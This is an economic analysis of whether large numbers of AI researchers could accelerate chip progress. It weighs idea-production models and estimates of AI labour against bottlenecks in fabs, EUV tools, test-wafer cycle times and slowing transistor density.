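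Defensive research is unlikely to explain the whole decline in the productivity of chip research. For it to do so, the useful share of chip research would have had to fall to about 6 percent by 2014, even if all of it was useful in 1971. If the share fell to 50 percent, useful research still rose ninefold, which gives a β of about 0.15.

To the extent that defensive research is the cause, adding researchers to the same companies would achieve less than one would expect from their number, and new competitors would make better use of them. AI could weaken defensive hiring in particular, because hiring researchers to keep them from rivals works best when the supply of researchers is hard to expand. If rivals can run another copy of an AI researcher, a company cannot keep it from them by employing it.

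Bloom and colleagues also mention that basic research may have declined, since publicly funded research in the US has fallen as a share of GDP. Basic research can lead to a new technology that is easy to improve at first, and applied research then uses up the easy improvements. Fort and colleagues see signs of such a cycle in breakthrough patents, which surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell. Guzey and colleagues note that someone studying progress in mechanical gears or vacuum tubes could not have known that transistors would replace them.

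If a lack of basic research is causing the slowdown, hiring more engineers to refine existing chips would not address the cause. New researchers would help more by looking for materials and devices that could replace today's transistors, although the results might take decades to reach production. Companies have limited reason to pay for this work because rivals can often use the results too. Cheap AI researchers would lower the cost, but governments or universities might still have to fund it.

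## How many AI researchers there could be and whether their work would add up

How cheap AI researchers become depends partly on how many of them the world's computers can run. Forecasters estimate that number by dividing the computing capacity available for running AI by the capacity needed to do one researcher's work. They express the result in researcher equivalents, the number of people it would take to do the same work.

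### Converting chips into researchers

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so estimates of how many AI researchers there could be are usually based on how many tokens models can process per day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 AI chips and used about 44 percent of them to run models and the rest for training and experiments. The chips that ran models could perform about 10^25 operations a day, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. After checking against usage data, Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

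Converting tokens into days of human work is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing by the computing power of a human brain instead gives about 100,000 workers.

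*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the token method to research. It takes 10 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI and divides by the 500,000 tokens that models used on AI research tasks of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

Both estimates measure how much AI labor could be run, but give little evidence of how capable it would be. Epoch AI's 7 million workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues assume that AI as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than current models, which still fail at some research tasks. If a day of expert work took 100 times as much computing as they assume, their estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000.

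MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, start much lower, with an illustrative 100,000 AI researchers against about 10 million human researchers in all fields. Each year, running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing as the year before, and the computing available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate they would outnumber human researchers after about 17 months. In a more cautious scenario, with fivefold annual growth, it would take nearly three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the trends last until AI matches human researchers, that developers use the gains to run more copies, and that research keeps a constant share of computing.

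Little of this growth would come from better chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, puts the figure at about 1.5-fold. Either rate accounts for only about a tenth of the doublings in a 25-fold increase, and better software and larger budgets account for the rest. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow enormously even if chips stopped improving.

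### How many of them would work on chips

Chip research would have to compete with other uses of the same computers. Epoch AI's usage data suggest that customers already used about 20 trillion tokens a day, roughly the most Epoch thinks OpenAI could produce. AI companies also want AI researchers to work on their own software. If only 1 percent of Chan and colleagues' 20 million worked on chips, that would be 200,000. Intel's 2015 research budget was equivalent to 120,000 effective researchers, though it also paid for equipment.

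Prices offer another way to estimate the chip industry's share. Epoch AI compares a software engineer, who costs $50 to $100 an hour, with GPT-5, which could do an hour of the same work for $1 to $10. At those prices, a chip company that spent its salary budget on AI would get 5 to 100 times as much work as its staff do, on the tasks AI can do. To get a thousand times as much, prices would have to fall by another factor of 10 to 200. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, the fall would take between 20 months and four years. They caution that more capable AI may need much more computing. Competition from other buyers could also keep prices up.

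### What a thousandfold increase would achieve

In the idea production function, progress at a given moment is proportional to S^λ, where S is research effort. The table shows the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase in S, starting from growth of 35 percent a year. Each row uses the value of β that keeps r at 5, so all three rows fit the history of Moore's law.

| λ | β | Immediate speed-up | Time to first doubling | Chip level after one year |
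|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1,000-fold | 19 hours | 1.8 billion |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 178-fold | 4 days | 5.8 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 32-fold | 24 days | 1,700 |

The results in the first two rows are physically impossible, since a fab takes months to produce the first chips of a new design. Even the last row implies 21 years of Moore's law in one year. The formula must therefore fail somewhere between the modest increases of the past and a thousandfold jump, whatever value λ has had so far.

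Estimates of λ vary widely, and none of these comes from chip research. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, a value that Bloom and colleagues tried as a robustness check, and cite evidence from Charles Jones and John Williams that λ is above 0.5. The finding that a US company gets about 40 percent more patents when it doubles its research suggests a λ closer to 0.5. Chan and colleagues report an average of 1.40 for three areas of AI research, which would turn a thousandfold increase in researchers into a 16,000-fold speed-up. They warn that the underlying study measured labour by counting the people named on published papers. Computing also grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from more computing.

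A better estimate of λ from historical data would not settle the matter. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these models only on research that grew by a few percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the number rises by a factor of k, the formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 + λ · ln(k)

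Here λ describes the effect of a small increase from today's level. With λ at 0.75, 10 percent more researchers speed up progress by about 7 percent under either formula, so we could hardly tell the formulas apart by observing ordinary growth in research. But a thousandfold increase makes progress 178 times as fast under the first formula and only about 6 times as fast under the second.

Even a sixfold speed-up would at first raise chip density by about 216 percent a year, doubling it every four months. With β at 0.15, density would rise about 600-fold in five years, a gain that would take 18 years at the old pace. If physics and fabs allowed it, a thousandfold increase in research effort would restore the old pace for a long time, even under the pessimistic formula.

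### Duplicated work, sequential steps and coordination

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the point that repeating the same work adds output in production but not in research. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that produce the same blueprint have achieved no more than one team would.

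Suppose 1,000 ideas for improving a chip are worth trying at a given moment, and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would try about 95 different ideas, and 1,000 would try about 632. Ten thousand would try practically all of them, and after that more researchers would add nothing until the results suggested new ideas. If a manager assigned the ideas to avoid overlap, 1,000 researchers could cover them all, but there would still be only 1,000 ideas to try.

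Some steps also have to follow one another. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Adding engineers, however many, cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably in several rounds. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted work, applies Amdahl's law and treats the novel part of a task as the part that people cannot divide up. Under that law, if 1 percent of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand times as many researchers finish the work 91 times as fast. If 10 percent does, they finish it only about ten times as fast.

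Large teams also spend more time keeping each other informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, the observation that communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 1,000 people form about 500,000. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing work into parts that interact little, but this is harder when a change to one part of a chip affects many others.

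AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without months of training, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time improvement, but there would still be a limit on how many researchers are useful. Rival chip companies would also still keep their results secret, so their AI researchers would repeat each other's work, as their engineers do now.

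Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology". It includes software for managing teams of AI agents, and simulators accurate enough to test many changes at once. In this model, progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the capacity to use them. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why little can be learned from past data about how the capacity to use them limits progress.

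For the chip feedback loop, this adds a condition beyond r exceeding 1. If the capacity to use researchers grows at least as fast as their number, progress accelerates as the standard model predicts. If it grows faster than the technology but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate of chip technology without making it rise indefinitely.

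Researchers have barely studied which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Chip companies could run this test on circuit layout, where software can score the results. They would learn less from running it on process development, where scoring requires physical tests.

### Declining talent among added researchers

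When a field expands, it may have to recruit people who are less suited to research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the number of US researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their average ability, inferred from earnings, fell by 49 percent. People who moved into or out of research earned about 6 percent less as researchers than those who stayed, which suggests that the last people a field recruits are less able than its average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline in ability to the expansion of college education, which drew in less able students.

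Six times as many researchers with half the average ability do only about three times as much effective research. This would look like a λ of about 0.6 to someone who counted researchers but ignored their ability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this work as evidence that declining talent accounts for about half of the apparent duplication effect. They conclude that λ should be closer to 1 for AI. If λ rose halfway from 0.75 to 1, to about 0.875, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about 420-fold instead of 178-fold.

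That conclusion goes further than Ekerdt and Wu do. They estimate a 49 percent fall in researchers' ability and treat it as separate from λ. Talent declines only while researchers' share of the workforce is rising, whereas a λ below 1 keeps reducing returns as long as the number of researchers grows, even if their share stays constant. Correcting for talent therefore raises the estimate of λ only if the original estimate mixed up the two effects. Ekerdt and Wu also studied the whole US economy, and chip companies may have been more or less successful at recruiting talented researchers.

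The millionth copy of an AI is as able as the first, so adding copies doesn't lower the average ability of researchers the way hiring more people can. The size of this advantage is uncertain.

### Copies that think alike

The same uniformity is also a drawback, because copies share the same biases and so may favour the same approaches and miss the same mistakes. Trammell argues that even if every copy of a current model were as smart as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

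Statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. If n researchers estimate which of two designs will work better, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If their errors are uncorrelated, 1,000 researchers count as 1,000 independent researchers. They count as 91 if the correlation is 0.01, ten if it is 0.1, and one if their errors are identical.

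This limit applies to judgements, such as which material to pursue or whether a proof is sound. It matters much less when copies divide up work that a computer can check, such as searching for faster circuit layouts, because identical programs can each search a different region. Teams of AI are currently much less diverse than teams of people. Chip companies could add diversity by combining models from several developers, and Trammell expects that further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

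### The burden of knowledge

In a supplement to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) use patents to look for declining talent among inventors. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for year and field. They acknowledge that ability may not be the whole explanation. Later inventors may have had more to learn before they could do important work.

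Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in his 2009 paper on inventors' rising age and growing teams. Newcomers can avoid some of the extra study by specialising in a smaller part of their field, but a project then needs more people, who have to coordinate. A chip engineer of the 1960s could understand most of the manufacturing process, while a modern process needs experts in optics, chemistry, materials and software.

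AI could avoid much of this burden. Each new engineer has to study for years, but a developer can train a model once and copy it any number of times. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that one AI could be an expert in many fields, and could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a subject that is only five years old. An AI that understood both circuit design and manufacturing might notice a solution that two specialists would miss.

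The burden of knowledge makes human researchers less productive as a technology advances, and β includes this effect. If AI researchers do not share the limits of human learning, some of the measured decline in research productivity would not apply to them, and past data may understate what they could do. It is unknown how much of the decline in chip research comes from this burden.

Copying a model does not give it knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the skills that chip engineers pass on to their apprentices. The technicians who run a particular production line may know more about it than even an AI trained on every published paper on lithography.

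### More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

A developer with more computing power can run more copies, let each copy do more thinking in a given time, or run a more capable model. A count of researcher equivalents doesn't show which of these the developer chose. If each AI worked ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, about 670,000 copies would amount to 20 million researcher equivalents.

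Extra speed avoids the problems that hold λ below 1, because a faster team doesn't have more members to coordinate. If experiments sped up as much, a team that worked ten times as fast would make ten times the progress in the same time. The table splits a thousandfold increase in thinking between the speed and the number of researchers, with λ at 0.5.

| Increase in speed | Increase in number | Speed-up of research |
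|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 100-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 316-fold |
| 1,000-fold | None | 1,000-fold |

The last rows are the least realistic, since hardware limits how fast a model can run and experiments don't speed up when the model does. Suppose a project takes 100 days of thinking that researchers can't divide among themselves, and 100 days of waiting for test wafers. Ten times as many researchers would still need 200 days. Researchers who thought ten times as fast would need 110 days, and infinitely fast ones would still need 100.

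Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options. Chess may exaggerate the point, because voting is a poor way to combine many people's work, and chip research is easier to divide into parts than a chess game.

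In Benjamin Jones's weak-link model, extra ability helps most when it lets AI take over tasks that still hold up the work. Ability could also help researchers learn more from scarce equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. A team that can run only 100 test wafers a month would gain far more from one researcher who can tell which 50 of those tests are unnecessary than from another thousand researchers with the same ideas.

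## How far chip research depends on fabs, tools and experiments

Some of the work of turning an idea into a chip happens at a desk or on a computer. The rest is building machines, processing wafers and waiting for results, which more researchers cannot always speed up.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on a wafer by projecting light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the previous generation of machines. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machines need mirrors instead of lenses, and a vacuum around them.

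More than 30 years passed between the first EUV images and the first phones with EUV-made chips. The dates below come from Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), a history on ASML's website. The last column is a rough judgement based on that account.

| Years | Stage | What took most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to 1997 | First images in laboratories | Theory, small experiments and the search for funding |
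| 1997 to 2006 | First complete prototypes | Designing and building mirrors, light sources and vacuum equipment |
| 2006 to 2010 | Trials at two research centres | Processing test wafers and measuring them |
| 2010 to 2013 | Pre-production machines | Building machines and correcting their faults |
| 2013 to 2019 | Production machines | Raising power and reliability, and chip companies' own trials |

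The early stages of EUV development were by far the cheapest. A consortium of US chip companies and national laboratories spent about $270 million over six years from 1997, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026). That money paid for the first demonstration that EUV light could print dense chip features. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Works in Progress cites estimates that the industry had invested over $20 billion in EUV by 2014, so the consortium spent little more than 1 percent of the total.

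More researchers could probably have shortened the first stage, because lack of support delayed it. The audience was sceptical when Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images in 1986. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was received with such hostility at a conference that he vowed never to speak about EUV again. Cheap AI researchers would let companies pursue many unpopular ideas at once, at least on paper.

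The later delays had more to do with machines. EUV machines make their light by firing two laser pulses at each of 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and for years the light fell short of the 250 watts needed to process 125 wafers an hour. Teams from ASML and TSMC also halved the size of the droplets, so that less debris settled on the mirror and the machine ran longer between repairs. Their target was 500 wafers a day for a month, and testing that takes a month however fast the engineers think. Work on the light source continues. ASML's *Our business strategy* reports a first 1,000-watt source in April 2025, after 25 years of engineering.

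Chip companies then needed one or two process nodes to learn how to use the machines, according to Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme. They had to adapt their masks, photoresist and design software, and a change to one affected the others. Benschop had once expected volume production in 2006, 13 years before it began.

A good idea can still save years of experiments. In the early 2000s, Nikon tried to print finer lines with 157-nanometre light, which required lenses made of a rare, brittle crystal. The industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this approach before Nikon gave up in 2005. Burn Lin, a researcher at TSMC, had advised ASML to keep the existing 193-nanometre light and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water sharpened the focus, and ASML became the market leader. An AI with more ideas like this would speed up chip research even if each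 experiment took as long as before.

### Gate-all-around transistors

A new transistor shape can reach production sooner than a new kind of light for printing chips. One recent shape is the gate-all-around transistor, in which the electrode that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. Samsung introduced the design with its 3-nanometre node, and TSMC and Intel followed, according to heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*.

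Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is developing its own version of a process that IBM announced in 2021. More than 150 Rapidus engineers went to a research centre in Albany, New York, to learn the process alongside IBM, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. About 80 of them later returned to Japan to adapt it for production. Rapidus plans mass production for 2027, six years after IBM's announcement, though it also had to build its first fab in that time.

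According to TSMC's annual report, the last stages of work on its 2-nanometre node in 2025 consisted of stabilising the basic process, improving transistors and wiring, testing reliability and raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Each step requires engineers' analysis, but that analysis depends on measurements from real wafers.

### How long a test wafer takes

A 2-nanometre wafer typically spends 120 days in production, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). Kazunari Ishimaru of Rapidus says advanced chips take nearly six months. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the time at about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre node and much longer for 3 nanometres. Each new node adds steps, and EUV exposures alone number 30 to 35 for a 3-nanometre wafer.

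At 120 days per full test, a team that needs each result to plan the next test can run only three a year. A problem that takes six tests therefore takes about two years, whether ten people or 10,000 AI researchers study the results. Rapidus promises 50 days for ordinary wafers, which would cut the six tests to about ten months, and 15 days for urgent ones, which would cut them to about three.

Rapidus hopes to achieve this by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. In simulations that Ishimaru presents, this change shortens production time by 40 percent, or by 60 percent if wafers also travel in groups of 13 instead of 25. But Tom's Hardware notes that some tools then handle fewer wafers and that the equipment is more complex and expensive, which raises the cost of faster tests.

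Researchers can answer some questions before a wafer is finished, because engineers can measure a transistor before the fab adds the many layers of wiring above it. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had results from its first gate-all-around transistors 12 days after the first wafers entered the fab. Such a test can show that a transistor switches properly, but not that billions of them will work together in a product.

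Reaching a commercial yield takes about a year at advanced nodes, compared with three to six months at older ones, according to *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, a report by the consultancy Futurum. Futurum also puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000. At that price, the wafers for a test on a group of 25 cost $500,000 to $750,000, as much as five to seven effective researchers for a year at $100,000 each. If AI made researchers almost free, wafers would make up most of the test's cost.

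### How few fabs and toolmakers work at the frontier

TSMC made 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. Each machine costs more than $120 million and has over 100,000 components, and ASML buys almost all of its parts from more than 5,000 companies. In 2022, when ASML was trying to raise output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, the head of its EUV factory thought suppliers' capacity was the main difficulty.

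SemiAnalysis estimated that ten EUV machines, at $150 million each, could handle about 15,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres. By that estimate, a fab that produces 60,000 wafers a month needs 40 EUV machines, which alone would cost $6 billion. ASML would have needed about a year to make that many at its 2022 rate. In 2024, TSMC put the cost of three planned fabs in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each.

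Building a fab takes several years. TSMC began work on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and took 21 months to put up the building, install the first tools and process its first wafers, in June 2025. If it meets its target for mass production, the project will have taken about four years.

Fab construction can speed up when demand is strong enough. TSMC used to build or convert an average of four fab phases (sections of a factory site) a year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company raised this to nine a year in 2025 and 2026. But customers want most of that capacity for products, and researchers have to compete with them for it.

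The cost of developing each node is rising too. *The R&D Crisis redux* (Hutcheson, 2025) estimates that it has grown by close to 30 percent per node and will reach $8 billion to $10 billion for a future "7 angstrom" node. If a new node arrives every two to three years, 30 percent per node is 9 to 14 percent a year. Subtracting annual wage growth of 3 or 4 percent leaves a rate roughly in line with the 7 percent annual growth in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole industry.

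TSMC could afford this. It spent NT$246 billion, or about $8 billion, on research in 2025, only 6.5 percent of its revenue. Its operating profit in the fourth quarter was 54 percent of revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But Conversable Economist (2025) points out that chip manufacturers have to reinvest half or more of a factory's revenue immediately to keep up with new technology. Companies with smaller sales can afford much less. Hutcheson notes that the industry got through an earlier cost crisis by merging and collaborating, and that few companies are left to merge.

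Because of this concentration, AI researchers outside these few companies would have hardly anywhere to test a new manufacturing process. But having so few companies at the frontier also means that fewer teams repeat each other's work.

### How companies divide their research budgets

NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, surveys companies about their research costs. The table is based on its 2022 figures, from *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. Chip companies spent $47.4 billion on research in the US that year, and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment spent $5.4 billion.

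| Share of research spending | Chip companies | Toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 63% | 57% |
| Materials and supplies | 10% | 12% |
| Equipment, leases and depreciation | 7% | 9% |
| Other costs | 20% | 22% |

Staff therefore accounted for 62 percent of the two industries' combined spending. Davidson and colleagues assume a very similar share, with human thought making up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. The table counts equipment mainly as depreciation, which spreads its cost over several years. Chip companies invested $5.0 billion in research buildings, equipment and software in 2021. Counting that investment in place of depreciation lowers their staff share from 63 percent to about 60.

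But staff pay overstates spending on thinking, because it also covers technicians and support staff. In 2021, they made up about 14 percent of research employees at chip companies and 43 percent at toolmakers. If they cost as much per person as researchers, researchers account for about 54 percent of research spending at chip companies and 32 percent at toolmakers. Technicians probably earn less, so researchers' true shares are probably somewhat higher. Researchers also spend part of their time in laboratories, which the survey does not separate from time spent thinking.

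The national figures also leave out most of the work that TSMC does in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, but they probably include a lot of circuit design by companies without fabs. Thought may well make up more than 60 percent of the inputs to circuit design, but much less than that in process development.

These corrections affect the speed of the feedback loop more than whether it accelerates. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, the equation for chip progress diverges after about 7 years with a share of 60 percent, about 8 years with 54 percent, and more than 20 years with 32 percent. All three shares are above the 20 percent threshold for acceleration.

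A more serious problem is that budgets measure spending, and an input can hold up research without costing much. If a team of engineers waits four months for a small batch of wafers, their salaries may well exceed the cost of the wafers. Labour then makes up most of the project's recorded cost, although cheaper labour would hardly speed it up. Even if labour accounts for 60 percent of spending, more of it can make up for missing wafers only if the two are good substitutes, and weak-link models assume they are not.

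Delays alone slow the loop. Ishimaru estimates that a specialised chip takes about three years from concept to shipment. Suppose AI supplies 60 percent of the inputs, the other inputs stay fixed, and the number of AI researchers depends on how good chips were three years earlier. Ten doublings of chip performance then take about 13 years, compared with 6.7 without the delay and 20 on the old trend. But for the first seven years, progress is slightly slower than the old trend, because the industry has stopped expanding its other inputs and the better chips have not yet had much effect.

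The 60 percent figure is thus a reasonable estimate of how chip research spending is divided, though it is probably too high for process development. It is a poor guide to how quickly research could speed up.

### Choosing better experiments

Companies can get around a shortage of experiments in several ways, but few need only more researchers. Choosing experiments carefully comes closest. Suppose a process has five settings, such as temperature and gas pressure, and engineers want to try three values of each. Testing all 243 combinations, one per wafer, would take ten batches of 25 wafers. If a fab could process only one batch at a time, at 120 days each, the tests would take more than three years. Researchers who could pick the 25 most useful combinations would finish in four months.

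More AI researchers could do this planning, but they would help less once the remaining uncertainty is about something nobody has measured, because the team then has to run a test to learn more.

### Simulation

Simulation could replace some tests. Gottscho, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Innovating at Speed and at Scale*, propose "digital twins", computer models of manufacturing processes that engineers keep updating with data from real tools. An engineer could then use the model to check whether a new material is likely to work with the rest of the process.

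AI researchers could write such models, and more computing power would let them run more simulations. But the models also need measurements from many tools and processes, and companies keep those measurements to themselves. Gottscho and colleagues expect researchers to still need prototypes, to confirm what a model predicts and to supply it with new data. Simulation reduces the number of wafers each advance requires. More researchers can reduce that number further only if the models are accurate enough to trust.

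### Small samples and automated laboratories

Production fabs are poor places for experiments. Gottscho and colleagues explain that most run at full capacity to stay profitable, and that their operators refuse new materials because they might contaminate the tools. Even on a research line for full-size (300 mm) wafers, a tool often supports only one standard process, and researchers are reluctant to run unusual tests for fear of breaking it.

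One proposal is for laboratories that work on "coupons", small pieces of material that are cheaper and quicker to process. Robots could run such a laboratory day and night, with AI choosing each experiment based on the last result. This would suit early trials of materials, where researchers have many candidates and can measure simple properties.

A process that works on a coupon, a small test piece, may not work evenly across a full wafer. Gottscho and colleagues call the problem of converting one into the other "extraordinarily complex". Until someone solves it, automated laboratories could produce promising materials faster than pilot lines can test them. AI researchers can run these laboratories well, but output still depends on how many robots and instruments a company buys.

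### More informative test wafers

Engineers could also learn more from each wafer. Transmission electron microscopes give the most accurate pictures of a new device, but they are expensive and laborious to use. Gottscho and colleagues recommend faster instruments that measure a wafer during production without destroying it. Processing wafers one at a time also helps because engineers can change a setting after each wafer instead of waiting for a whole batch.

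One wafer can carry many different test circuits, and AI could help design them. The manufacturing process is harder to vary within a wafer, because a furnace heats the whole wafer to the same temperature. Additional researchers would therefore learn more per wafer about circuits than about many process steps. New instruments, like other chip-making tools, also take time to develop and build.

### Shared pilot lines

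Companies can share research fabs that none of them would build alone. ASML sent early EUV prototypes to imec, a Belgian research centre where companies try out each other's machines under near-production conditions. Works in Progress reports that seeing ASML's machine there led TSMC to partner in developing EUV. Nikon and Canon kept their research to themselves, and each had to solve every problem at its own expense.

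Shared lines give more researchers access to experiments and reduce duplicated work. They would be especially useful if AI produced many good ideas at universities and start-ups, which have no fabs. But most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested unless more lines were built.

### Better designs on existing nodes

Additional researchers alone could help most in circuit design. Ishimaru says a new chip takes three years, of which nearly six months go to manufacturing the wafers. Much of the rest is design and checking, which engineers do on computers. If AI could do that work in weeks, a new chip might take less than a year. Davidson and colleagues expect companies that want faster AI progress to turn to new chip designs early on, because these don't require changes to the fab.

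Better design can make chips faster even without a newer manufacturing process, as Google's AI chips show. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports that the third generation of these chips performed two to four times as many operations per second as NVIDIA's widely used V100, despite being made on an older 16-nanometre process rather than the V100's 12-nanometre one. Google's chips were faster because they specialised in the calculations that AI requires. In 2022, however, NVIDIA's newest general-purpose chips still led a standard AI benchmark.

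Constantin estimates that specialised designs could make chips up to ten times as fast. That is a little over three doublings, or less than seven years of progress at the old pace. Memory bandwidth may also limit the gain. It rose 30-fold over 20 years while processors' peak speed rose 90,000-fold, so a faster processor may spend more of its time waiting for data. Designers can reduce this waiting by rearranging chips and software, but fitting more transistors into the same area still requires a new process node.

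## How much chip progress has slowed and how much room physics leaves

A new process node used to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. TSMC says its 2-nanometre node, N2, which entered production in late 2025, makes chips only a little over 15 percent denser than the 3-nanometre node before it. Yet the computing buyers get per dollar from AI chips has recently grown faster than Moore's law.

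### Which measures have slowed

| Measure | Period | Improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density at TSMC | 2020–2028, partly planned | 1.8-fold | 9.5 years |
| Density of on-chip memory cells at TSMC | 2020–2028, partly planned | 1.24-fold | 26 years |
| Transistors per dollar | 2011–2023 | None | None |
| Operations per joule, AI chips | Up to 2024 | 40 percent a year | 2 years |
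| Operations per second per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49 percent a year | 1.7 years |

The figure for chip density combines three steps. Density rose 1.3-fold from the 5-nanometre node to the main version of the 3-nanometre node, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, and 1.15-fold from there to N2. The next full node, A14, is due in 2028 and should add about 20 percent, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report on a TSMC conference paper. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have risen 16-fold in the eight years to 2028.

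TSMC's rivals trail it in transistor density. Measurements cited in All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* put TSMC's N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's newest node and 231 million for Samsung's. Intermediate versions of a node add little density. For example, N2U, a refinement of N2 due in 2028, will raise the density of logic circuits by 2 to 3 percent, according to TSMC (2026).

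Logic circuits, which do the calculations, have improved more than whole chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reports that their density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 between the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes. TSMC's figure for chip density assumes a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*. If these are shares of the area and only logic shrinks, a 1.6-fold gain in logic density makes the whole chip 1.23 times as dense, and no gain in logic density could make the chip more than twice as dense.

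The memory in this mix is SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself. One SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres at the 5-nanometre node, and WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) found the same size at the main 3-nanometre node. TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of the company's research, lists 0.021 again for N2, though some news reports gave a smaller cell. TSMC made N2's memory about 10 percent denser by reducing the circuits around the cells. A14 should bring the cell below 0.017.

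The cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28-nanometre node, according to data that Constantin cites. By the 3-nanometre node it had risen back to its level of around 2005. Moore's original forecast was about the number of components per chip that minimises the cost of each one, so by that standard Moore's law ended more than a decade ago. A new node lowers the cost per transistor only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer, so a 15 percent gain in density lowers it only if the wafer price rises by less than 15 percent.

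Improvement in energy efficiency slowed earlier and then partly recovered. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, according to studies cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). For the leading AI chips, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) found that efficiency doubled every two years.

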